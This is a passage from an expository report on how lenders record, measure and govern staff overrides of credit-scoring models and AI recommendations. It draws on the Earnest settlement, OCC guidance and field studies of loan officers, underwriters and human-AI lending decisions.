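The record should contain the score, the cut-off in force that day, the final decision and price, the ground for the override, the evidence supporting it and the names of both employees. The date matters because lenders change their cut-offs. Approving someone at 11% is an override when the cut-off is 10%, but it is routine a month later if the lender has raised the cut-off to 12%. In 1997 the OCC recommended a running log of events that affect lending, and noted that many banks didn't keep one.

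### Earnest's student loans

Earnest, an American student lender, had a written rule about who must approve exceptions, but its underwriters allegedly ignored it for years. This is the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's account, from the *Assurance of Discontinuance* that settled the state's investigation in July 2025. Earnest denied the allegations, and the case never went to trial.

Earnest's automated process had three stages, called "prescreen decline", "quick decline" and "risk score", and applied knockout rules in the first two. Until June 30, 2023, one set of these rules refused non-citizens who didn't have at least a green card, which gives permanent residence. It refused them at the prescreen stage, before they had submitted a full application and before anyone had considered whether they could repay, so an underwriter would have had no file to read or score to override. The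 Attorney General alleged that the rule risked discrimination by national origin, in breach of the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

For applicants who got further, the models recommended whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any exception. The Attorney General alleged that, in practice, underwriters could override both recommendations on their own until 2018. The company had no written policy on how to decide on exceptions, and staff had no set practice for recording them.

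Earnest gave its underwriters a five-page appendix of factors to consider, but no policy on how to balance them. With a list that long, an underwriter could probably find support for almost any outcome. Their judgements rested partly on a theory that certain degrees and careers predicted a high income later, so an applicant with a job at a top law firm could get a better rate than the score indicated. A single manual adjustment could change whether an application was approved. Internal messages showed underwriters unsure whether to approve or refuse applications, and included discussions of individual colleagues' biases. Some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different results.

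Earnest's records of why it refused people were unreliable too. An employee who refused an application by hand chose one to three reasons from a fixed drop-down menu. Versions of the menu left out educational factors that the models used, such as the rank of the applicant's school and the type of degree. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another one. Earnest later used a separate model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the first model had refused the applicant, without being able to see how it had reached that result. Lenders must by law give applicants accurate reasons, but a menu like this also misleads the lender, because any analysis of its refusals by reason would count reasons that weren't the real ones.

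Earnest's early decisions also influenced a later model. Its model for refinancing student loans began as a scorecard. People chose the variables and weights, expecting them to predict default. Until September 2017 one variable was the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate of loan defaults at the applicant's college. The Attorney General alleged that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest designed its later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions. A model that copies past decisions reflects whom the lender used to favour, which may differ from who repaid. Underwriters will rarely override such a model, because it already recommends what they would have chosen.

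Earnest paid $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). For its knockout rules, it agreed to:

- end the green-card rule and make sure that no underwriting model reproduces it;
- keep an inventory of every rule, with the facts it uses, its thresholds, the period it was in use and its test results;
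- test the rules for discrimination every year, and again after events that its policy must specify;
- put a named steward in charge of this work.

For any human underwriting it still does, it agreed to:

- train underwriters in discrimination and consumer law;
- check their decisions and policies every year;
- control overrides and adjustments to scores or prices so that they don't break those laws;
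- document every decision and keep the documents for at least four years.

For each applicant, Earnest must also keep the model's prediction, a note of how it used the prediction, the decision, the price and the loan's repayment history. These records, together with the grounds for each override, are almost everything a lender needs to check its overrides. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office set no limit on the number of overrides and left Earnest to decide which grounds are good enough.

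### How examiners told banks to count overrides

The OCC bulletin of 1997 gave banks a formula for each direction. On a scale where a higher score means a lower risk, they are

low-side override rate = approvals below the cut-off ÷ applicants below the cut-off

high-side override rate = refusals above the cut-off ÷ applicants above the cut-off.

Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 7,000 pass the cut-off and 3,000 fail it. Staff approve 200 of the 3,000 and refuse 350 of the 7,000. The low-side rate is 6.7% and the high-side rate is 5%. The lender would report a low-side rate of 2% if it divided the 200 approvals by all applications, or 2.9% if it divided them by the 6,850 loans it made.

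The OCC also objected to how banks with referral bands counted overrides. Banks commonly excluded everyone in the band. In the OCC's example, a band from 190 to 210, they counted only refusals above 210 and approvals below 190. The OCC called this inappropriate and recommended using 210 as the cut-off for the analysis, so that every approval in the band would count as a low-side override. Longhofer disagrees and does not consider approving an applicant in the band an override.

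The choice can change the figures enormously. Take a lender with 1,000 applicants, of whom 400 score above the band, 500 in it and 100 below it. Reviewers approve 430 of the 500, and staff approve 2 of the 100. The banks' method gives a low-side rate of 2%, and the OCC's gives 432 out of 600, or 72%. The 2% leaves out 430 loans that depended on human judgement, and their results need checking as much as those of the two loans approved below the band. Even so, the 72% does not mean that staff ignore the score. The simplest solution is to report the band on a separate line.

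The OCC told banks to set their own maximum override rates without giving a number. In its view, whether a rate was excessive depended on the product, on whether the model made the decision or informed it, and on how recently the bank had moved to automated underwriting. Bankers still looked for a number, and Compliance Action (1999), a trade publication, repeated the "word on the street" that OCC examiners used an unwritten guideline of 10%. It advised banks to start an audit at 5% or less, but didn't specify the denominator for these percentages. The lender with 10,000 applicants would reach the 5% threshold under the OCC's low-side formula but stay well below it as a share of all applications.

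A limit on overrides works better if reaching it triggers an audit than if it prevents further overrides. If a lender allows 150 low-side overrides a year and has used them all by October, it must refuse a deserving applicant who needs one in November because of how many others it has already approved.

On April 17, 2026, the OCC withdrew the 1997 bulletin and its appendix and issued new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which it says is not enforceable. A summary by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), notes that the new guidance omits the detailed discussion of override analysis in earlier guidance.

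The *Fair Lending* handbook remains in place, and no title in the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to December 2, suggests that the OCC has withdrawn it. The handbook tells examiners to find out who may override scores, on what criteria and with what documentation, and to obtain counts of overrides by type and direction. Its definitions are broader than those of 1997. Approving an applicant who has a passing score but exceeds the bank's debt limit is a low-side override, because the limit is also a standard criterion. The definitions also cover prices. Charging a borrower more than the bank's policy indicates is a high-side override, and charging less is a low-side one. Earnest's discount for the lawyer would therefore be a low-side override even with a passing score.

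The OCC's *Fair Lending* (2025) records that the agency removed disparate impact from the handbook in July 2025 and told examiners to stop looking for it. Disparate impact arises when a rule applies equally to everyone but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Examiners still look for disparate treatment, which means treating similar applicants differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Overrides mostly raise concerns about disparate treatment, so the change affects them less than it affects the models.

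The handbook deals with discrimination and gives a bank little help in finding out whether its overrides lose money. The FDIC (2024), the federal deposit insurer, still has on its website a March 2007 examination manual that offers some guidance on this for credit cards. The manual tells examiners to check that managers review override reports and track how the loans perform, and to assess any effect on the quality of the bank's lending. The OCC's *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management*, a general handbook issued in June 2026, has sections on lending authorities and automated credit approval.

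### A worked override report

Return to the lender with a single cut-off at a 10% chance of default and 200 low-side overrides. Suppose 24 of those borrowers default. At a profit of $600 on each repaid loan and a loss of $5,400 on each default, the overrides bring in

176 × $600 − 24 × $5,400 = $105,600 − $129,600 = −$24,000.

The lender loses $120 per loan. It would have broken even with 20 defaults.

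The underwriters may still have known something the scores missed. Suppose the scores gave these 200 people an average default risk of 16%, which would have meant 32 defaults and a loss of $72,000. The underwriters then seem to have picked applicants who were safer than their scores indicated, but not safe enough to be profitable. Alternatively, the model may overstate the risk below the cut-off, where the lender has little recent evidence. A report therefore needs to compare the defaults with both the number the scores predicted and the break-even number. It should also separate the overrides by their grounds, as the OCC recommended.

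| Ground for the override | Loans | Defaults predicted | Actual defaults | Profit or loss per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New information, with documents | 120 | 19 | 8 | $200 |
| Underwriter's intuition | 80 | 13 | 16 | −$600 |
| All low-side overrides | 200 | 32 | 24 | −$120 |

In this invented case, the documented overrides made money, but the intuitive ones lost more than the documented ones earned. If both groups were equally likely to default, a gap as large as the one between 6.7% and 20% would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The lender should keep the documented overrides and stop the intuitive ones. The OCC also advised stopping overrides that a bank can't show to be effective. A ban on all overrides would have forgone the $24,000 of profit from the documented ones.

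The total alone is much weaker evidence. With 24 defaults in 200 loans, the underlying default rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 17%, which includes the break-even point. The lender would need about 1,000 overrides to know the rate to within two percentage points. It would also have to wait, because borrowers' quality may not become apparent until 18 to 24 months after the loan, according to the OCC.

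Compliance Action suggested a quicker check. If a disproportionate number of the bad loans were overrides, it argued, the bank has evidence that the scoring system is working and the loan officer's judgment isn't. This check is unfair to the loan officer because it ignores what the overrides earned. If 4% of the borrowers who passed the cut-off defaulted, the documented overrides, at 6.7%, would be overrepresented among the bad loans even though they earned $200 each.

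None of this is possible for high-side overrides, because the 350 applicants whom staff refused despite passing scores have no repayment record with the lender to show whether staff were right. Suppose their average predicted risk was 5%. If the scores were right, each loan would have earned $300 on average, and the refusals cost the lender $105,000. If staff had correctly spotted people with a true risk of 20%, the refusals saved the lender $210,000.

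The lender can still check whether the stated grounds were true, for example whether the applicant had lost a job. It can also look at how borrowers with the same feature have repaid. If underwriters often refuse people for having changed jobs recently, the lender can check the repayment records of existing borrowers who had recent job changes. To find out directly whether the refused applicants would have repaid, it has to approve a random sample of them, as it would to test a reviewer in a referral band.

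### What high, low and uneven rates can mean

Michael LaCour-Little of Wells Fargo told the San Francisco Fed that overrides tend to be most frequent when a score omits important risk factors, and that a high override rate may be a sign that the lender should redevelop the score. The reasons recorded for the overrides can confirm this. If the reason for half of them is a record of paying rent on time, rent payments probably belong in the model.

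The OCC also accepted that override rates could rise temporarily while a bank moved to a new system and its staff learned to trust it. A bank may also be using overrides to expand one type of lending. A person quoted in American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* thought this acceptable if the bank granted the overrides fairly. Lowering the cut-off for that type of loan would achieve the same thing more openly.

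When overrides are frequent, staff may simply be disregarding the score. The FDIC manual describes a high volume of overrides as "equivalent to having no cut-off score". It also warns that overrides can seriously compromise checks on the model, because staff hand-picked the borrowers who were approved below the cut-off.

A low override rate may show that the model and the cut-off suit the lender's applicants, but it may also mean that staff have no time to disagree, or that they use their discretion in ways the report doesn't record. If an employee enters irregular earnings as steady income, the score changes, and the approval that follows isn't an override. Helping one applicant correct an error in a credit report, but not the next, can also change who is approved without producing an override. To catch this, the OCC handbook tells examiners to compare 50 refused applicants from a protected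 group who scored just below the cut-off with 50 approved applicants from a comparison group who scored just above it. Examiners check whether staff described both groups' qualifications in the same way and gave them the same help.

In the San Francisco Fed collection, Dan Immergluck pointed out that a lender can also leave overriding to the mortgage brokers who bring in its loans, and so have few or no overrides of its own. He argued that regulators should make clear that lenders are liable for any discrimination by those brokers.

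An average rate can also hide large differences between branches or employees. Compliance Action advised auditors to check whether a pattern of overrides comes from one employee who trusts their own judgement over the score. That employee may be careless, or may handle most of the self-employed applicants, whose files contain more information that the model can't use. Comparing each employee's results with the predicted defaults helps to distinguish the two, although one person may have made too few overrides to tell.

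Differences in override rates between racial groups need even more care. Immergluck cites the case of Deposit Guaranty, a lender found to have favoured non-minority applicants in its overrides. But comparing the rates can neither prove unequal treatment nor rule it out. If more of one group's failing applicants score just below the cut-off, that group will get more low-side overrides even from an underwriter who treats everyone alike.

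The OCC handbook therefore has examiners compare individual files as well as overall rates. Suppose a bank approved a white applicant with a 14% risk of default because an illness explained the late payments. Examiners look for minority applicants the bank refused at a risk of 14% or lower and check whether an illness explained their late payments too. If they find one, the bank has to justify the difference. For high-side overrides, examiners start with a minority applicant the bank refused and look for white applicants with equal or worse scores whom it approved despite the problem it cited in the refusal. Examiners can make these comparisons only if the bank recorded its real reasons, which Earnest's drop-down menu sometimes prevented.

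## Training, incentives and workload of the staff who review

Staff who are allowed to overrule a model also need an incentive to do so. Suppose the lender in the loan example has a single cut-off at 10%, an applicant scores 12%, and the underwriter learns something that puts the true risk at 5%. Approving the loan is worth $300 to the lender on average, but the underwriter gets none of it. Nobody notices if the borrower repays, but if the borrower defaults, the file shows that the underwriter approved the loan despite a warning. Refusing takes one click, and nobody will find out whether the applicant would have repaid. A sensible underwriter may well refuse, even though the written policy allows an approval.

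### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Staff can err by accepting a model's output when their own evidence should have led them to disagree (automation bias), or by rejecting it even where the model is more reliable than their own judgement (algorithm aversion). The rate at which staff agree with the model isn't enough to identify either error. For example, an underwriter who accepts 98 of 100 recommendations shows automation bias only if some of those 98 files contained good evidence against the recommendation.

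*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to algorithmic advice. People tend to turn against an algorithm after they see it make mistakes, even if it does better than a person would. But lay people often give an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person. Studies of people who oversee a model also conflict. In one, they were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. In another, workers on a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

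Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, offer a theory of when each tendency wins. Write *J* for the chance that someone follows a recommendation that conflicts with their own view, and *b* for their starting tendency to do so. In the first version of the theory,

*J* = *b* + *f*(share of earlier cases that came with a recommendation),

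where *f* rises with the share, because people get used to relying on information that is always there. In the second version, *J* falls as high-risk warnings become more common, since people can act on only so many. In the third, it falls as they see more of the model's errors. Raji and Liu explored these ideas by simulation, using data from a court experiment, and haven't measured them in a workplace.

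If the theory is right, staff who see a score on every file will tend towards automation bias, and staff who see constant alarms will tend towards aversion. In lending, visible errors should also lead underwriters to distrust the model's approvals far more than its refusals, because a lender sees outcomes only for the people it approved.

A more accurate model may make staff less attentive. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to try as the system improves, so a very good model can lead to worse joint decisions than a weaker one. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, an underwriter who carefully reads 20 files a day will find about two errors daily. If one in 200 is wrong, the same underwriter will find about one error every two weeks, and may well stop looking.

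### Showing loan staff the model's reasons

In the field experiment *The Power of Disagreement*, people evaluated loan applications with a highly accurate algorithm. The experiment varied whether they had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. The people and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, though the size of the gain differed across the four conditions.

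Tian Lu, the researcher interviewed in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, says the experiment varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind a recommendation. Seeing those factors barely changed how often evaluators disagreed with it, but helped them disagree in the right cases. The experiment is therefore not a case for telling staff to be sceptical, although the article introduces it as evidence that loan officers decide better when someone encourages them to question AI.

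The useful cue for evaluators was a recommendation that seemed to contradict itself. For example, a model might recommend refusal while listing a long employment record and no missed payments among its main factors, which would give an evaluator who noticed the mismatch a reason to look again. According to Lu, the gains came from a fairly small number of such corrections. They reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals.

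Too much disagreement made decisions worse. *The Power of Disagreement* also found that general differences in how the evaluators and the algorithm made decisions increased disagreement but added no value. A lender that set its underwriters a quota of overrides would probably get more of this useless disagreement. Lu gives no figures for the gains, so a lender would need its own trial to find out whether showing the rationale is worth the cost.

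Staff also need facts to compare with the rationale. In a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* found that evaluators made better decisions when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, similarly found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information did. If an underwriter has only the model's own data, a phone call to the applicant might help more than an explanation of the score.

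### An experiment with two equally good scores

Lee and colleagues tested whether a score sways experts when a slightly different model would have produced a different one. They worked with a highly selective American university during its 2022 admissions cycle and built two models to predict which applicants it would admit. Both models used the same method and kinds of data, but one was trained on one year of past decisions and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, Lee and colleagues randomly chose which score the admissions officers would see.

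They call the quantity of interest algorithmic sensitivity. Among the applicants on whom the models disagreed, it is

average chance of admission if officers see the higher score − average chance if they see the lower one.

The estimate was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance. Larger gaps between the two scores didn't produce larger or more consistent effects.

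Lee and colleagues say the data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so even a one-point effect would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

The officers may also have largely ignored the score, or they may have taken it seriously but discounted modest differences. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it didn't test whether officers notice when a score is wrong. It does show that agreement between scores and decisions is weak evidence that officers follow the scores. Applicants with higher displayed scores were admitted much more often, but showing officers a higher score made little difference. The models were trained on the university's past decisions, so they largely predicted what the officers would have decided anyway.

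Lenders' staff may be more swayed by a score than the university's officers were. The university gave its officers a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, with no cut-off and no recommendation, and the officers also read essays and reference letters. An underwriter who sees "refuse" and has little else in the file is in a much weaker position to resist.

### Changing the inputs to get a passing score

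Staff can also get around a model without openly disagreeing with it. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studies a large European bank that didn't let its loan officers override a refusal. An officer entered the applicant's details, and the system gave a rating from 1 (best) to 24 and refused anyone beyond the cut-off. But the officer could alter the details and ask for a new rating. Officers' bonuses, which could reach 25% of their salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether the borrowers repaid.

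One officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with €23,000 of debts and an income of €1,900 a month. The application failed because its rating was 12 and the cut-off was 11. The officer raised the recorded income to €1,950 and reduced the recorded debts to €10,000, which lowered the rating to 11. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, and the application failed again. The officer put the figure back to €10,000 and made the loan.

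Officers requested 442,255 ratings for 242,011 applications. In January 2009 the bank tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 without lowering its officers' targets, and the repeated attempts shifted to the new cut-off. After the change, officers made an average of 2.76 attempts on applications first rated 12, compared with 1.93 on those first rated 11.

Some officers were no doubt correcting honest mistakes, but honest corrections shouldn't bunch at the cut-off or lead to more defaults. Berg and colleagues compared loans that ended up exactly at the cut-off:

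| Period | Default rate after one or two attempts | Default rate after more than two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 14 (2008) | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| Cut-off at 11 (from 2009) | 7.8% | 10.1% |

They found no significant gap at other ratings. Defaults were also higher when officers had reduced an applicant's debts or costs. An officer can do that by leaving something out, whereas adding income requires a document. In the published version of the research, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) estimate that these incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

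An override report at this bank would have shown no overrides. The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt for each application, and the researchers found the earlier ones in a risk management system that the bank had rarely used for this purpose. A lender should keep every attempt and require a document whenever a changed figure moves an application across the cut-off.

The institution should also look at what it pays its staff for. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied a company that switched loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. Officers made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger and the default rate rose by 28%. The obvious remedy is to tie part of the pay to repayment, though the lender then has to hold back that part until the loans have had time to default. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*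 (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) finds that loan officers add more to an AI's recommendations when their employer judges them on both the quantity and the quality of their loans.

### Ratings written for a second approver

A second signature is the usual safeguard against such behaviour, but loan officers can anticipate it. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, examined 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. The rating model combined financial data with the loan officer's answers to seven questions about matters such as the quality of the firm's management. The loan officer could then override the result by filing a report with reasons. About three-quarters of the ratings also needed approval from a credit officer, whose pay, unlike the loan officer's, did not depend on lending volume.

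When a rating needed approval, loan officers proposed one that was on average about 0.2 notches higher on an eight-notch scale. Credit officers reversed only about one inflated notch in eight. They were more likely to reverse overrides, and rarely changed generous answers to the seven questions. Experienced loan officers did more of their inflating through those answers, and less through overrides, than their less experienced colleagues.

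The credit officers' corrections also weren't clearly related to which clients later defaulted, but the loan officers' own adjustments were. Among financially weaker clients whose ratings nobody else had to approve, a one-notch upgrade was associated with a default rate about 4 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 12.5%. This part of the evidence is thin because it covers two banks and 161 defaults, and the banks didn't choose at random which ratings needed approval. Still, it suggests that the loan officers knew something useful and that the credit officers mostly just lowered ratings.

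A lender can still require a second approval but change what the approver checks. An approver who sees only the proposed rating can do little except lower it. With the evidence for each answer and the repayment record of the loan officer's earlier clients, the approver can tell whether an upgrade is justified. A track record might have helped the credit officers in the Swiss banks, who corrected loan officers who habitually inflated ratings about as often as they corrected everyone else.

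### Deciding before the score appears

Making reviewers commit to a view before they see the score can protect their independent judgement. Paravisini and Schoar (2015) tested this in *The Incentive Effect of Scores* at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small loans to businesses without audited accounts. A committee in each branch discussed applications. If it couldn't decide, it passed the case to a regional manager or sent the loan officer back for more information, both of which were expensive.

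A research assistant sat in on loan committees in eight branches for four months and randomly assigned each application to one of three procedures. The committee saw no score, saw the score at the start, or saw it only after making a provisional decision. Scores reduced the share of undecided cases from 11% to about 6.4%, and the loans performed no worse.

With the decide-first procedure, the share of cases decided rose by 5.2 percentage points, 3.9 of them before anyone had seen the score. At that stage, committee members had no new information except that their colleagues were about to see the score. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that this prospect made members use what they already knew. The procedure did not take significantly longer than showing the score at the start.

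But the committees almost never changed a provisional decision afterwards. This did little harm at BancaMia, because its model used only information from the loan officers' own files. At a lender whose model draws on thousands of variables, staff who stuck to their first view would be ignoring a lot of useful information. Such a lender could ask reviewers to write down a provisional estimate of the risk, then require them to explain any large gap between it and the score. An estimate is easier to revise than a decision, and the lender also gets the independent judgements it needs to test what its reviewers know.

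### Time, blame and training

In the BancaMia trial, committees spent 16% more time on each application when they had scores, about 5.5 minutes instead of 4.7, and the increase was concentrated in the applications that took longest anyway. Regional managers saved time because they received about half as many cases. A lender that expects scores to shorten its reviews may therefore hire too few reviewers.

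Production targets can make disagreement expensive for the person who disagrees. An underwriter with 40 files in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If documenting an override takes another 20 minutes, ten overrides use up 200 minutes and leave seven minutes per file. The lender can avoid this by counting the paperwork for an override as separate work. (An employer can also penalise disagreement directly, as when an insurer gives staff a target for keeping close to a model's prediction.)

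Accepting a recommendation should take about as much effort as overriding it. The Swiss banks required a report for an override but not for a generous answer to a question, and experienced staff gave generous answers instead. A lender still needs the reasons for overrides, but it can also ask for a short reason when staff accept a recommendation, at least in the referral band. It can also leave the decision box blank instead of filling in the model's answer.

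The lender must also decide who is responsible when an override goes wrong. The documented overrides in the invented override report made money even though eight of the borrowers defaulted. If the lender had disciplined the underwriters who approved those eight loans, underwriters would soon have stopped making documented overrides. The lender should instead bear the loss when an underwriter follows the policy and the evidence is genuine, and judge the underwriter on many decisions together. Underwriters should also be accountable for accepting a bad recommendation. If a file contains hospital letters that explain the missed payments and the underwriter refuses the loan without mentioning them, a supervisor should ask why.

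Training has to cover which facts the model already uses and which it doesn't have access to. Staff should also learn what a probability means, since people who expect some approved borrowers to default may be slower to lose trust in the model when some do.

The most useful exercise is probably practice on old files with known outcomes. Suppose a trainee gets 40 files, and the trainer has altered the data in 10 of them to make the recommendation wrong, but left evidence of the error in the file. A trainee who accepts 8 of those 10 relies too heavily on the recommendations, which is called automation bias. One who rejects 12 of the 30 sound recommendations trusts them too little and needs different advice. People are more alert during a test than during routine work, so the lender should repeat the exercise unannounced, with files that don't belong to current applicants.

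No course will outweigh a badly designed bonus. At the European bank, the more experienced officers made more scoring attempts.

### Loan memos drafted by AI

In business lending, the people who approve a loan usually read a memo that describes the borrower, the risks and the case for lending. *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan*, an October 2026 trade press article from PYMNTS, reports that banks are letting AI both score borrowers and draft these memos, often without updating their own rules. One article is weak evidence of how common this is, but using AI for both tasks changes what a reviewer can do.

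A loan officer who writes a memo has to read the accounts and may notice that the largest customer has stopped paying, while a reviewer who starts from a memo drafted by software sees only what the software selected. If the same system also produced the score, the score and the memo may share a mistake even though they look like separate evidence. For example, if the system misreads a one-off insurance payment as sales, the score will be too favourable and the memo will cite revenue growth as a strength.

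In *The Power of Disagreement*, evaluators caught errors when the algorithm's reasons didn't fit together. Software that writes a fluent memo to support a recommendation may also hide such mismatches, leaving the reviewer with no reason to be suspicious. This is an inference from the experiment, as nobody seems to have tested it with loan memos yet.

Drafting software could also make it harder for a loan officer to record €23,000 of debt as €10,000, but only if the software takes the debts directly from bank statements and credit records rather than from figures the officer typed in.

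*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a prototype that separates the model's prediction, the factors behind it, the relevant lending policy and the generated text, so that a reviewer can trace each one. The design is sensible, but the test of the whole workflow used one applicant and checked that all the parts were present and valid. It didn't measure whether reviewers made better decisions.

A bank that uses software to draft loan memos can have it write them without access to the score, link every figure to its source document and list the facts against the loan as well as those in favour. The bank can also have reviewers open the accounts and record a provisional view before they read the draft. To check whether reviewers read the accounts, it can omit an important fact from some practice memos, leave it in the accounts and count how many reviewers find it.

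## Whether staff discretion improves loan profits and default rates

Even careful staff with enough time can make worse lending decisions than the model they supervise. Researchers have measured the difference at lenders that replaced underwriters with a machine, let credit managers adjust a machine's score or gave loan officers the last word over an AI. In normal times, machines did better at judging recorded facts. Staff added something when they had soft information the model lacked, and again when the pandemic upset the economy, but poor incentives and tiredness reduced what they added. (These results don't show whether discretion treats protected groups fairly.)

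### Human and machine underwriters compared

In 2013, one of America's ten largest car lenders launched an automated underwriting system alongside its human underwriters. Each application went at random to the system or to a human. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that the system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often than the humans' loans.

Jansen and colleagues report that about 2 million applications led to roughly 140,000 loans. The borrowers were risky: they paid about 19% interest on average, and nearly a quarter of them defaulted. Loans handled by human underwriters made a profit of 26.4% of the amount lent, and the machine's loans made 2.7 percentage points more. The machine's default rate was 1.6 points lower, although its loans carried interest rates 0.44 points higher.

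About 41% of the loans were still running when the data ended, so Jansen and colleagues had to estimate their final profit. These estimates probably don't explain the machine's advantage, which was 2.5 points among the nearly 19,000 loans whose full term had passed. The advantage was also 2.4 points among loans with similar recorded features, so it didn't come simply from choosing borrowers with better records.

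The profit figure is the return on each dollar lent. It excludes the underwriters' pay, which would increase the machine's advantage if counted. It also excludes any loans lost because the machine's rates were higher, and counting those would reduce its advantage. These losses could matter because lenders compete for the loans through car dealers.

Indarte (2021), in a discussion also called *Rise of the Machines*, wanted data on the rejected applicants as well, to confirm that the lender had assigned applications at random. Indarte also asked whether algorithms would do worse on loans where soft information matters more, such as those to small businesses. Two other studies examined business credit, and in both, the lending process still included a machine's recommendation.

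### Adjusting a machine's score

Suppliers that let their customers pay later are also lenders, and many buy scores from Credit2B, a firm whose neural network predicts whether a business will pay on time and recommends a credit limit. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with the firm, whose advisory board included Costello, to test whether people could improve on its recommendations. In November 2018 they randomly gave about half of 428 suppliers a slider that moved the limit up or down, and told them to use it to account for private information about a customer.

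After that, the suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than the others did. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, and shifted credit towards customers with lower scores without lending more in total. Over the next two months, their customers' payment defaults fell by 13% more than the control group's.

In this experiment, a "default" means a balance that was up to date one month and up to 30 days late the next, which is much milder than a default on a car loan. But the suppliers with the slider also sent fewer debts to collection agencies.

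Nearly all the improvement came from private firms with no social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private firms on social media. Payment got worse among customers that many suppliers competed to serve. However, orders rose by 68% more at suppliers with the slider, so they may have accepted some late payment in return for sales, which would look like bad judgement if only defaults were measured.

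In *Technology is changing lending*, a published discussion of the experiment, Sutherland (2020) doubted that soft information explained the results. Lenders usually gather it over years, and it should matter most for private firms. Yet the slider led to larger changes for newer customers than for established ones, and apparently larger changes for listed companies than for private ones. Sutherland also noted that the control group was free to depart from the recommendations. Before the experiment, suppliers' limits differed from the recommendations by more than 50% on average, so the slider may simply have reminded people of discretion they already had.

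Costello and colleagues reasonably point out that suppliers check newer customers carefully at the start, when the model has few past transactions to learn from. They also had data on few listed companies, and the difference between listed and private firms wasn't statistically significant. Random assignment provides good evidence that the slider improved payment, but not that it did so by letting staff use soft information. If reminding staff to think about what they know was enough, a lender could get the same benefit without giving them any new authority.

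### Loan officers with the final say

Chen and colleagues studied a Chinese small-business lender where loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020 and an AI made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Regulators then capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover expected losses. The AI refused so many applicants that the business couldn't grow as planned, so the company hired new loan officers and gave them the final decision. An officer reads the AI's report, then spends about 30 minutes in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who took the application.

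Chen and colleagues don't compare the three periods. They take 18,490 loans from 2024 and estimate what each would have earned on the terms the AI recommended. The officer's contribution is

100 × (profit on the officer's terms − estimated profit on the AI's terms) ÷ amount lent.

The officers were more generous than the AI. They offered 162,000 yuan on average instead of 127,000, at 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and for 25 months instead of 17. In the December 2025 version of the study, they did better than the AI on 52% of loans, but a few very bad loans pulled their average contribution down to −0.5% of the amount lent.

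In May 2026, Chen and colleagues reported an average of +0.2%, with officers ahead on 57% of loans. The officers' average profit is 13,153 yuan per loan in both versions, but the AI's fell from 13,377 to 12,109 yuan because the researchers changed the interest rate they assumed for loans the AI had advised refusing. They first used the AI's suggested rate, which could be too high for a borrower to accept, and then switched to the average rate on the previous month's loans.

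A hypothetical loan shows how much the officer's measured contribution depends on the interest rate assumed for the AI's loan. Suppose an officer lends 160,000 yuan for a year at 14.5%. The AI had recommended refusing the loan, or lending 120,000 yuan at 18% if the company did lend. If the borrower repays, the officer's loan earns 23,200 yuan in interest. The AI's loan would have earned 21,600 yuan at 18%, so the officer's contribution is +1.0% of the amount the officer lent. At an average rate of 14.5%, the AI's loan would have earned only 17,400 yuan, and the officer's contribution rises to +3.6%.

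Miao Liu of Boston College, in a discussion of the work by Chen and colleagues, was more troubled by the assumption that loan terms don't affect whether a borrower defaults. Under that assumption, a borrower who defaults because an officer lent too much would also have defaulted on the AI's smaller loan.

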